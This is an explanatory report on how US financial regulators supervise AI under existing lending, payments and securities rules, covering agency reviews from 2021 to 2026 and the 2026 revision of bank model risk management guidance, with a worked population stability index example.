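# How US financial regulators are reviewing and adapting their existing rules for AI

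## How American financial supervisors reach AI through existing rules

The United States has no statute on artificial intelligence in finance. Federal and state agencies supervise the use of AI by banks, brokers and traders under existing laws on lending, payments, advice and markets, many of which are decades older than the technology. A lender that turns down an applicant because of a machine-generated score has the same duties under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 as a lender whose loan officer decides from a paper form. Several agencies are reviewing whether the older rules still suit AI and have begun to revise some of them.

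### Who supervises whom

Congress built the US financial regulatory system piecemeal, with large changes after financial crises. In *Who Regulates Whom?*, a guide for members of Congress, Labonte (2023) describes a system in which regulators overlap and both the states and the federal government oversee firms. A firm's supervisor usually depends much more on its charter, or operating license, than on what the firm does. As a result, two types of firm can carry on a similar activity under different regulators and rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2025).

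| Body | Whom it supervises | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | National banks, federal savings associations, federal branches of foreign banks | Prudential, plus consumer protection |
| Federal Reserve | Bank holding companies; state banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System | Prudential, plus consumer protection |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | Insured state banks outside the Federal Reserve System | Prudential, plus consumer protection |
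| National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) | Credit unions with a federal charter or federal insurance | Prudential, plus consumer protection |
| State agencies | State-chartered banks and credit unions, insurers, many nonbank lenders, smaller investment advisers | Both |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Banks with more than $10 billion in assets and certain nonbank lenders, on consumer law | Conduct |
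| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Exchanges, broker-dealers, investment advisers, funds | Mostly conduct |
| Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) | Broker-dealers that deal with the public | Mostly conduct |
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) | Futures exchanges, futures brokers, swap dealers | Mostly conduct |
| National Futures Association (NFA) | Its member firms in the derivatives industry | Mostly conduct |

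Prudential supervision aims to keep a financial firm solvent and soundly run, while conduct supervision covers how the firm treats customers and behaves in markets. Some agencies do both, since bank regulators also enforce consumer law and the SEC and CFTC also set capital requirements. The distinction still helps explain why one faulty lending model can concern two sets of officials. If the model approves too many bad risks, the bank loses money, which is a prudential matter. Rejecting good applicants of one ethnic group is a conduct matter, because it harms those applicants even though the bank may remain financially healthy.

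FINRA and the NFA are private bodies funded by their member firms. They write rules, inspect members and punish violations, FINRA under the SEC and the NFA under the CFTC. A large financial group can answer to most of the agencies in the table. The OCC supervises its national bank, the Federal Reserve supervises its parent company, the SEC and FINRA supervise its brokerage, and the CFTC and the NFA supervise its swaps business. If all four parts of the group share one AI system, no single agency sees all of its uses.

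### From statute to enforcement

A statute is an act of Congress. It often states a duty in broad terms and leaves an agency to fill in the detail by adopting a rule, also called a regulation. The agency usually publishes a draft and takes public comments before adopting the rule, which binds firms as law. For example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act is a statute, and Regulation B, the rule under it, spells out what a lender must tell an applicant it has refused.

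Guidance, a regulator's published view of good practice, has less force. A bank does not break the law merely by departing from it. The best-known example for AI is the banking agencies' guidance on model risk management, which they revised in 2026. In practice, guidance carries more weight than its legal status suggests, because the examiners who inspect banks also read it. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, makes this point about a framework that the OCC gave its examiners in November 2026, saying that it contains no enforceable standards but that banks can learn from it what examiners may look at.

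In an examination, supervisors read a firm's policies, test its records and question its staff. Officials at the four prudential regulators told the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, that they rely on their standard risk-based examinations to check how firms use AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that they review a bank's AI if they identify it as a relevant risk during planning, typically as part of a wider examination of safety and soundness, information technology or legal compliance. Some agencies have also run reviews devoted to AI, as the OCC did at seven large banks between 2019 and 2023. Enforcement comes last and can mean a formal order or a fine. In 2022, the CFPB acted against a large bank whose automated fraud detection system had unlawfully frozen customers' accounts. Banks settle many problems with their examiners well before that stage,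 and most communications between them are confidential by law, so the number of public AI cases is a poor measure of how often supervisors intervene.

### Technology-neutral rules

Officials at the federal financial regulators told GAO that existing financial law is generally technology-neutral, meaning it applies to an activity regardless of the tool used. In an example GAO takes from the Congressional Research Service, lending law applies whether a lender makes decisions with pencil and paper or with an AI model.

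Regulators have practical reasons to prefer technology-neutral rules. A rule written for AI needs a definition of AI, and researchers and industry have yet to agree on one. GAO notes that some regression techniques, which banks have used for decades, could arguably count. A narrow definition would tempt firms to relabel their software, while a broad one would cover many ordinary statistical methods. Agencies also do not have to rewrite neutral rules whenever the tools change, and firms remain responsible for complying with them when they use AI.

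The OCC notes in its examiner framework that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Rules that grew stricter with technical sophistication would put tighter controls on the drafting model, even though it could be the less risky of the two.

A neutrally worded rule can still be much harder for some lenders to meet than for others. Lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, which is easy enough when the decision came from a short scorecard. A lender whose model combines a very large number of variables may be unable to say which of them decided the case.

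Officials at most agencies told GAO that their statutory powers were generally sufficient for the time being. The exception was the NCUA, which has no authority to examine the technology companies that serve credit unions. Industry representatives mostly agreed with the majority of agencies, though several wanted clearer guidance on explainability (how well people can understand why a system produced a given output) and on refusal notices. Some added that uncertainty about the rules made firms slow to adopt AI. GAO did this work between November 2023 and May 2025, when financial firms used generative AI only in limited ways, mainly to make their own employees more productive. The views it collected are therefore weak evidence of whether existing rules can handle AI systems that act for customers.

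The agencies have not been strictly neutral between technologies. According to the OCC, the principles in the 2026 model guidance apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic.

### The basic terms

The general definition of AI in federal law, at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by people and make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The OCC's 2021 handbook on model risk, which Gorfine (2025) quoted in testimony to the House of Representatives, defines AI more loosely as computational tools applied to "tasks traditionally requiring human analysis." Either definition would cover most of the software discussed here, so the narrower terms are more useful to a bank working out which rules and guidance apply.

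Bank guidance defines a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates used for decisions. The current definition is in the 2026 guidance. A formula that estimates a borrower's likelihood of default from income and past debts is a model, even if it doesn't use AI.

Machine learning is a kind of AI in which a program improves at a task through experience, without a programmer writing the rules. Banks use it to score applicants who have no credit history, by finding patterns in records such as rent and utility payments.

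Generative AI produces text, code, images or other content in response to a prompt. GAO described one regional institution that was piloting a chatbot to answer employees' questions about internal policies and procedures. Generative AI sometimes produces false but convincing statements, known as hallucinations. Representatives of a large bank said these were a key reason banks did not use generative AI for credit underwriting.

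An AI agent plans and carries out actions through other systems with limited human direction. A bank's agent might read a customer's request to pay a builder, check the balance, choose a payment method and send the money. The bank can require an employee to approve each payment before it is sent (human in the loop), or have an employee watch payments as they happen and step in when something looks wrong (human on the loop).

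### "Super intelligence" in federal documents

Since the autumn of 2026, many federal documents have called artificial intelligence "super intelligence," or SI. President Trump ordered the change in Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, which he signed on September 29, 2026, and which appeared in the Federal Register on October 2 (91 Fed. Reg. 63129). The order requires executive departments and agencies to use the new term in letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material.

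The executive order renamed AI "super intelligence" (SI) without changing the law. SI takes over the existing definition in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), and earlier statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording until amended, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). A substantive change could follow. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of super intelligence. Only Congress can put a new definition into the statute.

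In a footnote to its November framework, the OCC defines super intelligence as the technologies previously called AI under that statute, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities." Examiners can use the reference to the statute to identify what to look at, but the quoted phrase adds no technology, and it is hard to see how it could change an examination.

The new term is easy to misunderstand, because technology companies typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, while the OCC framework deals with credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service. Usage is also inconsistent. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both "superintelligence" and "artificial intelligence" in State Department and Energy Department material, while California's governor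 has told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence." A bank's compliance staff therefore have to read the two terms as synonyms.

### How widely financial firms use AI

The most recent broad figures are international and don't measure adoption among American banks or securities firms specifically. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) put adoption at 75% for classical machine learning and 71% for generative AI. Among newer financial technology companies, 47% had adopted advanced AI and 19% had reached what the researchers call a transforming stage, compared with 30% and 6% of established institutions. Adoption can mean anything from a trial to a system that handles every customer.

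GAO describes how US financial firms use AI but doesn't give an adoption rate. Banks apply it to credit decisions, fraud and money-laundering checks, customer service and risk management. Securities and derivatives firms use it to decide how to place large orders without moving the price, to predict asset prices and to advise individual investors. Most of these applications relied on machine learning. One institution reported that its customer chatbot had handled more than two billion interactions.

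Supervisors have adopted AI more slowly than the firms. Of the 130 authorities in the Cambridge Judge Business School survey, 48% were still exploring AI for their own work or had not engaged with it, 33% were running pilots and 18% were expanding its use.

### One bank, three tasks

Suppose that a national bank with $50 billion in assets uses AI to screen loan applications, answer customers' questions and move money between accounts. Each task is subject to its own laws, and no agency has to approve the AI itself.

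The screening tool falls under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B. The bank may not discriminate on grounds such as race, sex or age, and it must give a refused applicant the specific reasons. If the tool draws on credit reports, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a separate notice. For home loans, the Fair Housing Act also applies. The CFPB examines a bank of this size for compliance with most federal consumer financial law, but not with the Fair Housing Act. The OCC, as prudential supervisor, assesses whether the scores predict default well enough to lend on. The 2026 model guidance covers the tool because it is a machine-learning model.

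When a bank's chatbot answers a customer, the main law that applies is the ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. A wrong answer about an overdraft fee can put the bank in breach of that ban even though no employee wrote it. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 limits what the bank may do with the personal details customers type in. If the chatbot recommends shares on behalf of the bank's affiliated brokerage, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest and FINRA's rules on communications with the public also apply. The bank keeps all of these duties when it buys the chatbot from an outside company, and the OCC can examine the supplier's service as though the bank performed it in-house.

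The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its Regulation E apply to the payment agent's transfers. If a customer reports that the agent sent the wrong amount, the bank must investigate, generally within ten business days, and correct any error it finds. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, the bank must also monitor the agent's transfers for signs of money laundering, as it does other transfers. But the bank has no detailed guidance on how to test the agent before giving it access to customers' accounts. Because the agent is agentic AI and the chatbot is generative AI, both fall outside the model guidance, and the OCC has to rely on its general power to act against unsafe or unsound practices.

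## The reviews: who ordered them and what they recommended

Technology-neutral rules apply to AI automatically, but someone still has to check whether they suit it. Federal bodies have tried to do this several times since 2021 by reviewing existing rules. A review normally has four steps. The reviewers list the laws, rules and guidance that govern an activity, then match the ways firms use AI to that list. Next they look for gaps, where no rule deals properly with a use of AI, or burdens, where a rule makes a use harder than the rule's purpose justifies. Finally, they recommend that an agency or Congress make changes.

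What reviewers recommend depends heavily on whether they look for gaps in the rules or for burdens. For example, Regulation B requires lenders to give refused borrowers specific reasons, which can be hard when the lenders use complex AI models. A reviewer looking for gaps might recommend that regulators tell lenders which methods of explanation are good enough, while one looking for burdens might recommend letting lenders give more general reasons.

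Some reviews concern a single set of rules. For example, a CFTC advisory committee made five recommendations on AI in derivatives markets, and the banking agencies have promised a request for information on AI models. Other reviews cover banking, securities and derivatives together, or the rules of several agencies.

### The 2021 request for information

In March 2021 the Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC, NCUA and CFPB jointly published a request for information, a list of questions that anyone may answer, about how financial institutions were using AI. The 17 questions covered explainability, data quality, cybersecurity, outside suppliers, fair lending, models that keep changing as new data arrive, and whether smaller institutions faced particular difficulties. An appendix listed the laws and guidance that the agencies considered relevant.

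The 2021 request gathered evidence but made no recommendations. Four years later, GAO's examples of AI-specific guidance all came from agencies acting alone. The CFPB had issued two circulars on the notices lenders send when they refuse credit, and CFTC staff had issued an advisory on AI in derivatives markets. Officials at the three banking agencies still pointed to their general guidance on models and outside suppliers. The 2021 questions are also dated, since they were written 20 months before ChatGPT's release.

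### Treasury's 2024 consultation

Treasury opened a wider consultation on June 12, 2024, covering insurers, asset managers and financial technology companies as well as banks. It described the consultation as one of several efforts to improve its understanding of AI in finance. In two months it received 103 comment letters from financial firms, consumer groups, technology providers, trade associations and others. *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* (Jensen and Laxton, 2024) summarizes the responses and sets out Treasury's recommendations.

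Respondents largely supported the existing laws but had six main requests:

- common definitions of AI models and systems
- clearer standards for data privacy, security and quality
- stronger protection for consumers
- guidance on how to comply with the consumer laws that already apply
- consistent federal standards, in place of conflicting state laws and uneven oversight of different firms
- more cooperation among governments, regulators and industry

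They disagreed about many of the details. Some wanted Treasury to consider the definitions of AI adopted by the European Union or the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Others thought Treasury's definition was too broad. They also differed on whether privacy laws such as the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act were sufficient. Insurance companies opposed federal rules on their use of AI because the states already regulate insurance.

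Respondents complained that banks and nonbanks could face different standards for the same activity. They were also unsure whether examiners would consider it enough for a bank to follow the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards.

Treasury made five recommendations in reply. Four amount to more coordination, analysis or information sharing, although some contain specific suggestions. For instance, Treasury proposed that regulators explain how the NIST framework fits with their own expectations and clarify how firms should test AI for discriminatory effects. Fifth, Treasury recommended that firms check each AI use against existing law before deployment and periodically afterwards.

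The consultation is better evidence of what people wanted clarified than of how many wanted it. Jensen and Laxton mostly attribute views to "many" or "some" respondents without giving numbers, and the respondents were self-selected. Treasury also cannot order the SEC or the Federal Reserve to rewrite a rule. Its report came out in December 2024, a month before a new administration took office.

### GAO's 2025 audit

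Congress amended the Dodd-Frank Act in 2011 to require GAO to review financial services regulation every year. For its May 2025 report, GAO interviewed seven regulators, six industry groups, three consumer and investor organizations, five research and consulting groups, four depository institutions and three technology providers. GAO cautions that these interviews do not represent all companies that develop or use AI in finance.

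Unlike Treasury, GAO compared the prudential regulators' guidance on models with an outside benchmark, the NIST framework. It found that the guidance of the OCC, FDIC and Federal Reserve generally aligned with the framework. The NCUA's guidance, which dated from October 2016, was too narrow to compare because it covered only models of interest rate risk, although credit unions had begun to use models for underwriting loans, detecting fraud and much else.

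GAO therefore recommended that the NCUA write more detailed guidance covering more kinds of models. It also repeated a 2015 recommendation that Congress consider letting the NCUA examine credit unions' technology suppliers. It made no recommendations to the other six regulators.

The audit also provides a rare count of supervisory actions on AI:

| Agency | Period | Actions related to AI |
|---|---|---|
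| OCC | Since fiscal year 2020 | 17 matters requiring attention (findings a bank must correct) |
| CFPB | Since 2020 | 6 enforcement actions |
| SEC | 2023 and 2024 | At least 8 enforcement actions |
| NCUA | Since fiscal year 2020 | 1 document of resolution (its formal list of problems to correct), plus 1 regional director's letter |

The NCUA's letter concerned a credit union whose AI program approved loans instantly without traditional steps such as verifying income. Some of the SEC's cases involved firms that made false claims about their use of AI. These actions confirm that regulators can apply their existing powers to AI, but there have been few of them, which could be because firms are behaving well or because supervisors are missing violations.

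The NCUA generally agreed with GAO's recommendation but has not yet carried it out. In March 2026 it told GAO that it had launched a web page of AI resources on topics such as data security and implementation. GAO still lists the recommendation as open because the page contains no detailed guidance on managing model risk.

### Treasury's lexicon and risk framework

Respondents in 2024 had asked for, among other things, shared definitions and a version of the NIST framework suited to finance. Treasury released both on February 19, 2026, as an AI lexicon and a Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework. Its announcement, *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*, presented them as support for the president's July 2025 AI Action Plan and did not mention Treasury's earlier report.

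The lexicon defines common AI concepts, capabilities and categories of risk, so that a bank's engineers, lawyers and supervisors can use the same words for the same things. *AI in the Crosshairs*, by the law firm Taft, reports that more than 100 financial institutions helped develop the framework. It has four parts: a questionnaire about how far a firm has adopted AI, a matrix of risks and controls, a user guidebook and a reference guide. Together, these set out 230 control objectives, which state what a firm's safeguards should achieve.

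Neither document is binding, but ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026), from another law firm, predicts that they will become an important reference in examinations, internal audits and supplier contracts, even where no regulator formally adopts them. Law firms have an interest in urging clients to prepare, but examiners do need some standard, and the 230 objectives provide an unusually detailed one. A bank that meets all of them still has no guarantee that its supervisor will accept the result, which is the uncertainty respondents described in 2024.

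The lexicon and framework were the first of six planned resources, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*. Treasury said the series would also address identity, fraud, explainability and data practices.

### The fintech order of May 2026

President Trump ordered a different kind of review on May 19, 2026, in Executive Order 14405, *Integrating Financial Technology Innovation Into Regulatory Frameworks* (2026). The order concerns rules that keep financial technology (fintech) firms out of the market. It states that some regulations and supervisory practices "form barriers to entry and primarily benefit incumbent financial services firms."

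The order gave the heads of the CFPB, SEC, NCUA, CFTC, FDIC and OCC 90 days to review their agencies' regulations, guidance, supervisory practices and application processes. Each agency had to identify items that "unduly impede" partnerships between fintech firms and supervised institutions such as banks, credit unions and broker-dealers. It also had to identify items it could amend to make it easier for eligible firms to obtain a bank charter, deposit insurance or another federal license. In doing so, the agencies had to balance innovation against safety and soundness, consumer and investor protection, market integrity and financial stability.

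Within 180 days of the order, each agency head also had to "take steps to encourage innovation" as a result of the review, in consultation with the president's economic policy assistant. The order does not specify what counts as a step, so an agency could propose a new rule, withdraw guidance or process applications faster.

The president directed the six agencies to do this work but only "requested" that the Federal Reserve do the same. He also asked the Fed to report separately, within 120 days, on whether nonbank financial companies and uninsured depository institutions could have direct access to the Fed's payment services. With direct access, a payments company could settle transactions without a partner bank, so no partner bank would check the company's software.

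Neither the order nor the accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Integrates Financial Technology Innovation into Regulatory Frameworks*, mentions AI. But the order defines a fintech firm as any nonbank company that uses or develops technology to offer financial services or support others in offering them, which is broad enough to include many AI companies. A company that sells banks an AI system for scoring loan applicants would qualify, and if a bank's vetting requirements made the system hard to sell, the review could cover those requirements. However, an agency could complete its review without considering AI.

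*White House Executive Order Signals Major Shift in Federal Policy for Fintechs* (2026), a post on the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, points out that the order does not itself change any law or regulation. It also does not give fintech firms a right to sue an agency that ignores it. Its effect depends on what the agencies do, and little of that is public.

| Deadline in 2026 | What was due | What is public |
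|---|---|---|
| August 17 | Reviews by the six agencies | No completed review found |
| September 16 | Federal Reserve's report on payment access | No conclusions public as of September 17 |
| November 15 | Steps by the six agencies to encourage innovation | No announcement under the order found |

The agencies may have met the August deadline even though no reviews have been published. The order did not require them to release their findings, according to *Regulators Have 90 Days to Rewrite FinTech Rules*, from the trade publication PYMNTS. The Federal Reserve's report was for the president. A day after it was due, PYMNTS's *Fed Deadline Passes as Payment Access Debate Continues* (2026) reported that the report's conclusions were not public.

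The CFTC did make part of its process public. On June 18 it issued a request for information and gave the public three weeks to respond. The agency asked whether its registration categories suited fintech firms and which requirements were no longer "fit for purpose" for technological reasons, according to the law firm Orrick's *CFTC seeks input on regulatory barriers impeding fintech partnerships in derivatives markets* (2026). An AI company could use the second question to object to a rule that assumes a human trader. The answers may lead to new guidance, interpretations or policy statements, according to *CFTC Issues RFI on Identifying Regulations to Facilitate Innovation and Competition* (2026), a notice from the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses in federal rulemaking.

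Industry groups' reactions to the order followed their commercial interests. American Banker's *Trump issues EO to revisit Fed master accounts for fintechs* reported that the Financial Technology Association welcomed the order as a win for consumers. The head of the community bankers' association asked policymakers to pause new policies on payment accounts, trust charters and stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a steady value) until they had assessed the policies' combined effect on local communities and the economy.

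### Looking for missing protection or for excess burden

Treasury and GAO looked mainly for gaps in protection, although both also recorded complaints about unclear rules. The fintech order addresses excessive regulatory burden but is not specifically about AI. Eight months before that order, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) invited the public to name federal rules, in any sector, that unnecessarily hinder AI.

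The notice describes five kinds of barrier. A rule may assume that humans do the work, for example by requiring constant human supervision. A statute may be impossible to apply to AI because it requires a human decision-maker. A rule may plausibly cover AI but leave unclear how a firm can comply, or it may restrict AI directly. The fifth kind lies within organizations, for example when an agency can grant a waiver but its staff don't know that. An agency can often fix the first kind with an exemption or a pilot program, but the second requires action by Congress.

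The argument for burden reviews is that needless rules also harm customers by depriving them of cheaper or better services. Compliance costs tend to burden small firms more, and the White House says that demanding requirements for managing outside suppliers favor established companies. There is also some evidence of what customers might miss when unclear rules make firms cautious. One AI provider told GAO that credit unions using its model had reported a 40 percent increase in credit approvals for women and people of color. However, the provider sells the model, and the figure does not measure how many of the additional borrowers repaid.

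Gap reviews are based on the fact that people harmed by a faulty system often cannot detect the fault. A rejected applicant cannot inspect the lender's model, and the lender may not be examining it closely. The OCC reviewed seven large banks and found many of their practices satisfactory, but some banks had classified their AI models as low risk, which can mean less frequent checks. All seven provided limited information on their efforts to evaluate bias. The SEC examined about 30 investment advisers in 2023 and found that most had no comprehensive policies on AI and that several had misrepresented their use of it.

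The findings GAO collected are more reliable than a vendor's sales figures because examiners had access to the firms. But they show weak practice at firms already under supervision, so they support closer examination at least as strongly as they support new rules. Closer examination requires staff, and Ryan (2026) argues in *The oversight gap* that more fintech charters and shrinking workforces at the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC will leave financial firms to act as their own technical auditors.

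The two approaches conflict most directly over outside suppliers. The White House sees vetting them as a barrier to new firms, while several respondents to Treasury wanted the vetting guidance to cover AI more fully, including the danger of many banks relying on a few providers. Cutting the vetting would help a small AI company win its first bank customer, but the bank would know less about the system it was buying. Jensen and Laxton report support for a proposal in the 2024 consultation that might ease the conflict, a short standard disclosure for AI products, similar to the nutrition label on food. A supplier could prepare it once for all its customers, and small banks would receive it even if they lacked the bargaining power to demand information. Treasury recommended that regulators and industry continue to develop the idea.

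## Model risk management in banks and its 2026 revision

Of the existing rules under review, the banking agencies' guidance on model risk management deals most directly with how a bank builds and checks its own AI. Model risk management is the testing, independent checking, monitoring and governance a bank uses to limit harm from wrong or misused models. The OCC published guidance on the subject in 2000, mostly about validation, an independent check that a model works as intended and is fit for its use. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC expanded the guidance to cover a model's whole life in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers call SR 11-7 after the number of the Federal Reserve letter that carried it. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC replaced it with a much shorter text of the same title, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2.

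In both versions, model risk arises from errors in a model or from a bank's misuse of a sound one, such as applying a score built for car loans to credit cards. In 2011 the agencies included damage to a bank's reputation among the possible results, but the 2026 definition covers only "adverse financial consequences." So if a faulty score leads a bank to reject a good applicant, the definition covers only the bank's financial loss, and lending law has to address the harm to the applicant.

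Suppose the national bank with $50 billion in assets wants to replace its old scorecard for personal loans with a machine-learning model that estimates how likely an applicant is to default within two years.

### Deciding whether the score is a model

Under the 2026 guidance, a model is a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that draws on theory from statistics, economics or finance to turn input data into numerical estimates. The score qualifies because it uses a statistical technique to turn an application into a probability. It is neither generative nor agentic, so the guidance covers it, along with fraud detection and loss forecasting systems built with conventional machine learning. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, described the remaining scope as traditional models and "basic AI applications" (Bowman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence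 in the Financial System*). "Basic" is a little misleading, because the guidance still covers a score that combines hundreds of variables in ways that are hard to trace.

The definition excludes simple arithmetic of the sort found in spreadsheets, and deterministic rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A rule that refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 45% of income would be excluded if a manager simply picked the figure, but arguably not if the bank chose it because a statistical study showed defaults climbing above that level. The agencies also do not define "complex", so a bank has to decide some of these cases itself.

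This step produces an entry in the model inventory, the bank's central list of its models. In 2011 the agencies suggested recording each model's purpose, inputs, outputs, restrictions, responsible staff and validation dates, and how long the bank expected it to remain valid. Under the 2026 text, the bank decides what to record, provided it is enough to understand the risks. The usual failure is that a business team treats a scoring tool as ordinary software, so nobody adds it to the inventory or schedules a validation.

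### Rating its materiality

The bank next decides how much scrutiny the score deserves. The 2026 guidance separates three considerations:

- **Exposure** is how much the model's output matters to business decisions. A bank can measure it, for example by the size of the loan portfolio.
- **Purpose** is what the model is for. The agencies generally see more risk in models that manage financial risk or help meet regulatory requirements.
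- **Inherent risk** comes from the model itself: its complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data.

Exposure and purpose together determine a model's materiality, and the bank then considers its inherent risk in light of that materiality. If the score is used to decide on $4 billion of loans a year, it is plainly material, and its complexity adds to the concern. A model that predicts which customers will open a marketing email could be just as complex and still be immaterial. The bank might only keep that model on the list and monitor its performance and any change in how staff use it.

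The resulting rating sets the depth of all later testing, so a model rated too low will be tested too lightly. This is why the OCC's finding that some large banks had rated their AI models as low risk is worrying. Ratings also go out of date, because a model piloted on 500 applicants may be immaterial at first, yet a year later the bank may use it to decide most of its loans.

When banks rate models one at a time, they can miss a weakness the models share. If a bank's credit-scoring model, credit-limit model and loss-forecasting model all use the same credit bureau file, a fault in that file affects all three. ProSight, an association for financial risk professionals, reports that one practitioner suggested banks assess this aggregate risk separately, in addition to rating each model.

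### Development and documentation

Developers start with a written statement of the model's purpose, such as "default within two years on unsecured personal loans of up to $30,000" for the score. They use it to decide which data to collect, and users can later check it to see whether they are applying the model beyond that purpose.

Developers then test the score on loans that were not used to train it. In an out-of-sample test, they set aside some loans from the same period as the training data. In an out-of-time test, they might train the score on loans made from 2021 to 2023 and test it on loans from 2024. The out-of-time test is usually harder because the economy and the applicants have changed. Both tests matter particularly for machine learning, since a flexible technique can fit random patterns in its training data almost perfectly and still predict poorly on new loans.

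A bank knows how its past borrowers repaid but not how the applicants it rejected would have repaid. It therefore has little evidence about applicants whom the new score would approve but the old scorecard would have rejected. The Federal Reserve and OCC advised in 2011 that developers track any data unrepresentative of the bank's portfolio, so that users know the limits.

Development produces the score, the test results and a document explaining both. Under the 2011 guidance, someone unfamiliar with a model should be able to learn from the document how it works, what it assumes and where it fails. The 2026 guidance only describes "adequate" documentation and its benefits. The agencies acknowledged in 2011 that developers who know a model well often see little point in writing everything down, and recommended giving developers incentives to do it. If the developers leave and the document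 is thin, the bank may be unable to explain why the score uses a certain variable.

When the FDIC adopted the older guidance, it reminded banks to check whether a model's variables raised fair lending risk. The 2026 guidance omits this reminder, but fair lending laws still apply.

### Validation

Validators then examine the score. They need to provide what both versions call "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by objective experts with enough standing in the bank to get a model changed.

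Validators begin with conceptual soundness, or whether the design makes sense. On an old scorecard, they can read the weight given to each variable and judge whether it is reasonable. A machine-learning score may have no weights that a person can read this way. The 2026 guidance therefore accepts that, for some models, it may be more practical to use interpretability measures (estimates of how much each input contributes to the output) or compare the model with others than to assess the theory.

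A validator can also use sensitivity analysis, which the Federal Reserve and OCC described in 2011. The validator changes an input slightly and sees how the output changes. If an extra $100 of monthly income raised an applicant's estimated chance of default from 4% to 9%, the score would be unstable and moving in the wrong direction. Changing several inputs together can reveal odd interactions that tests on single inputs miss.

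Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what borrowers did. Suppose the score gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default, which implies about 300 defaults. If the estimate were right and borrowers defaulted independently, the number would fall between about 267 and 333 in 95% of such groups. A count of 420 would need an explanation. The developers may have left out something important, or a recession may have hit many borrowers at once, in which case the assumption of independence is wrong and the range is too narrow.

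The score could still rank borrowers well. If the borrowers it rated riskiest defaulted most often, the bank could keep using it to choose between applicants, but not to set interest rates or reserves, which depend on the level of defaults. For this reason, the 2011 guidance recommended a range of tests.

Fully testing a two-year prediction takes two years, so the 2011 guidance called for adding "early warning" measures soon after a model's launch. For a loan score, one measure could be the share of borrowers who miss a payment in their first three months. The full test is still needed because some borrowers who make their early payments default later.

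Validators also benchmark the score, for example against the old scorecard or a credit bureau's score. A large disagreement is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which score is wrong. Close agreement is only partly reassuring, because both scores may rely on the same flawed data.

Validation produces a report that lists the limitations and supports a decision to approve the score, restrict it or reject it. In 2011 the agencies advised banks not to use a model with significant deficiencies until these were resolved, except under very tight constraints. They also allowed use before full validation in some cases, such as when data were lacking. The 2026 text gives "an urgent business need" as an example of a reason to use a model before full validation, with limits on use or closer monitoring as possible safeguards. This is realistic, but product teams consider nearly every launch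 urgent, and a validator without much time or standing may end up approving a score that the bank already uses to make decisions.

### Monitoring: a worked example

A score that passed validation can get worse without anyone touching it, because applicants and the economy change. Many lenders watch for this with the population stability index, which measures how far the spread of scores among current applicants has moved from the spread the bank expected, usually that of the development data. The bank sorts applicants into score bands and adds up, over all bands:

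(actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. In this example, band 1 holds the lowest scores, meaning the riskiest applicants.

| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 20% | 30% | +0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 30% | 25% | −0.05 | −0.182 | 0.009 |
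| 4 (highest) | 20% | 15% | −0.05 | −0.288 | 0.014 |
| **Total** | 100% | 100% | | | **0.064** |

The difference and the logarithm are both positive when a band grows and both negative when it shrinks, so each band adds zero or more to the index. Growth in one band therefore cannot cancel out shrinkage in another. The index is zero when the two distributions are identical.

Lenders commonly treat an index below 0.10 as stable, 0.10 to 0.25 as a shift worth investigating, and anything higher as a major change. These thresholds are industry convention, and neither the 2011 nor the 2026 guidance mentions the index, so the bank must justify its own thresholds.

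An index of 0.064 is too low to trigger the usual alarm. But the riskiest band has grown from 20% to 30% of applicants, and if the bank refuses everyone in it, refusals have risen by the same amount. A new advertising campaign may have attracted people with weaker credit, or a broken data feed may be recording missing incomes as zero, in which case the bank is refusing people by mistake. The index is the same in both cases, so someone has to check the inputs to find the cause.

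If only 50 people applied that month, chance alone would produce an average index of about 0.06 with four bands, even if the underlying population had not changed. With 5,000 applicants, that average would be about 0.0006, so an index of 0.064 would reflect a real shift.

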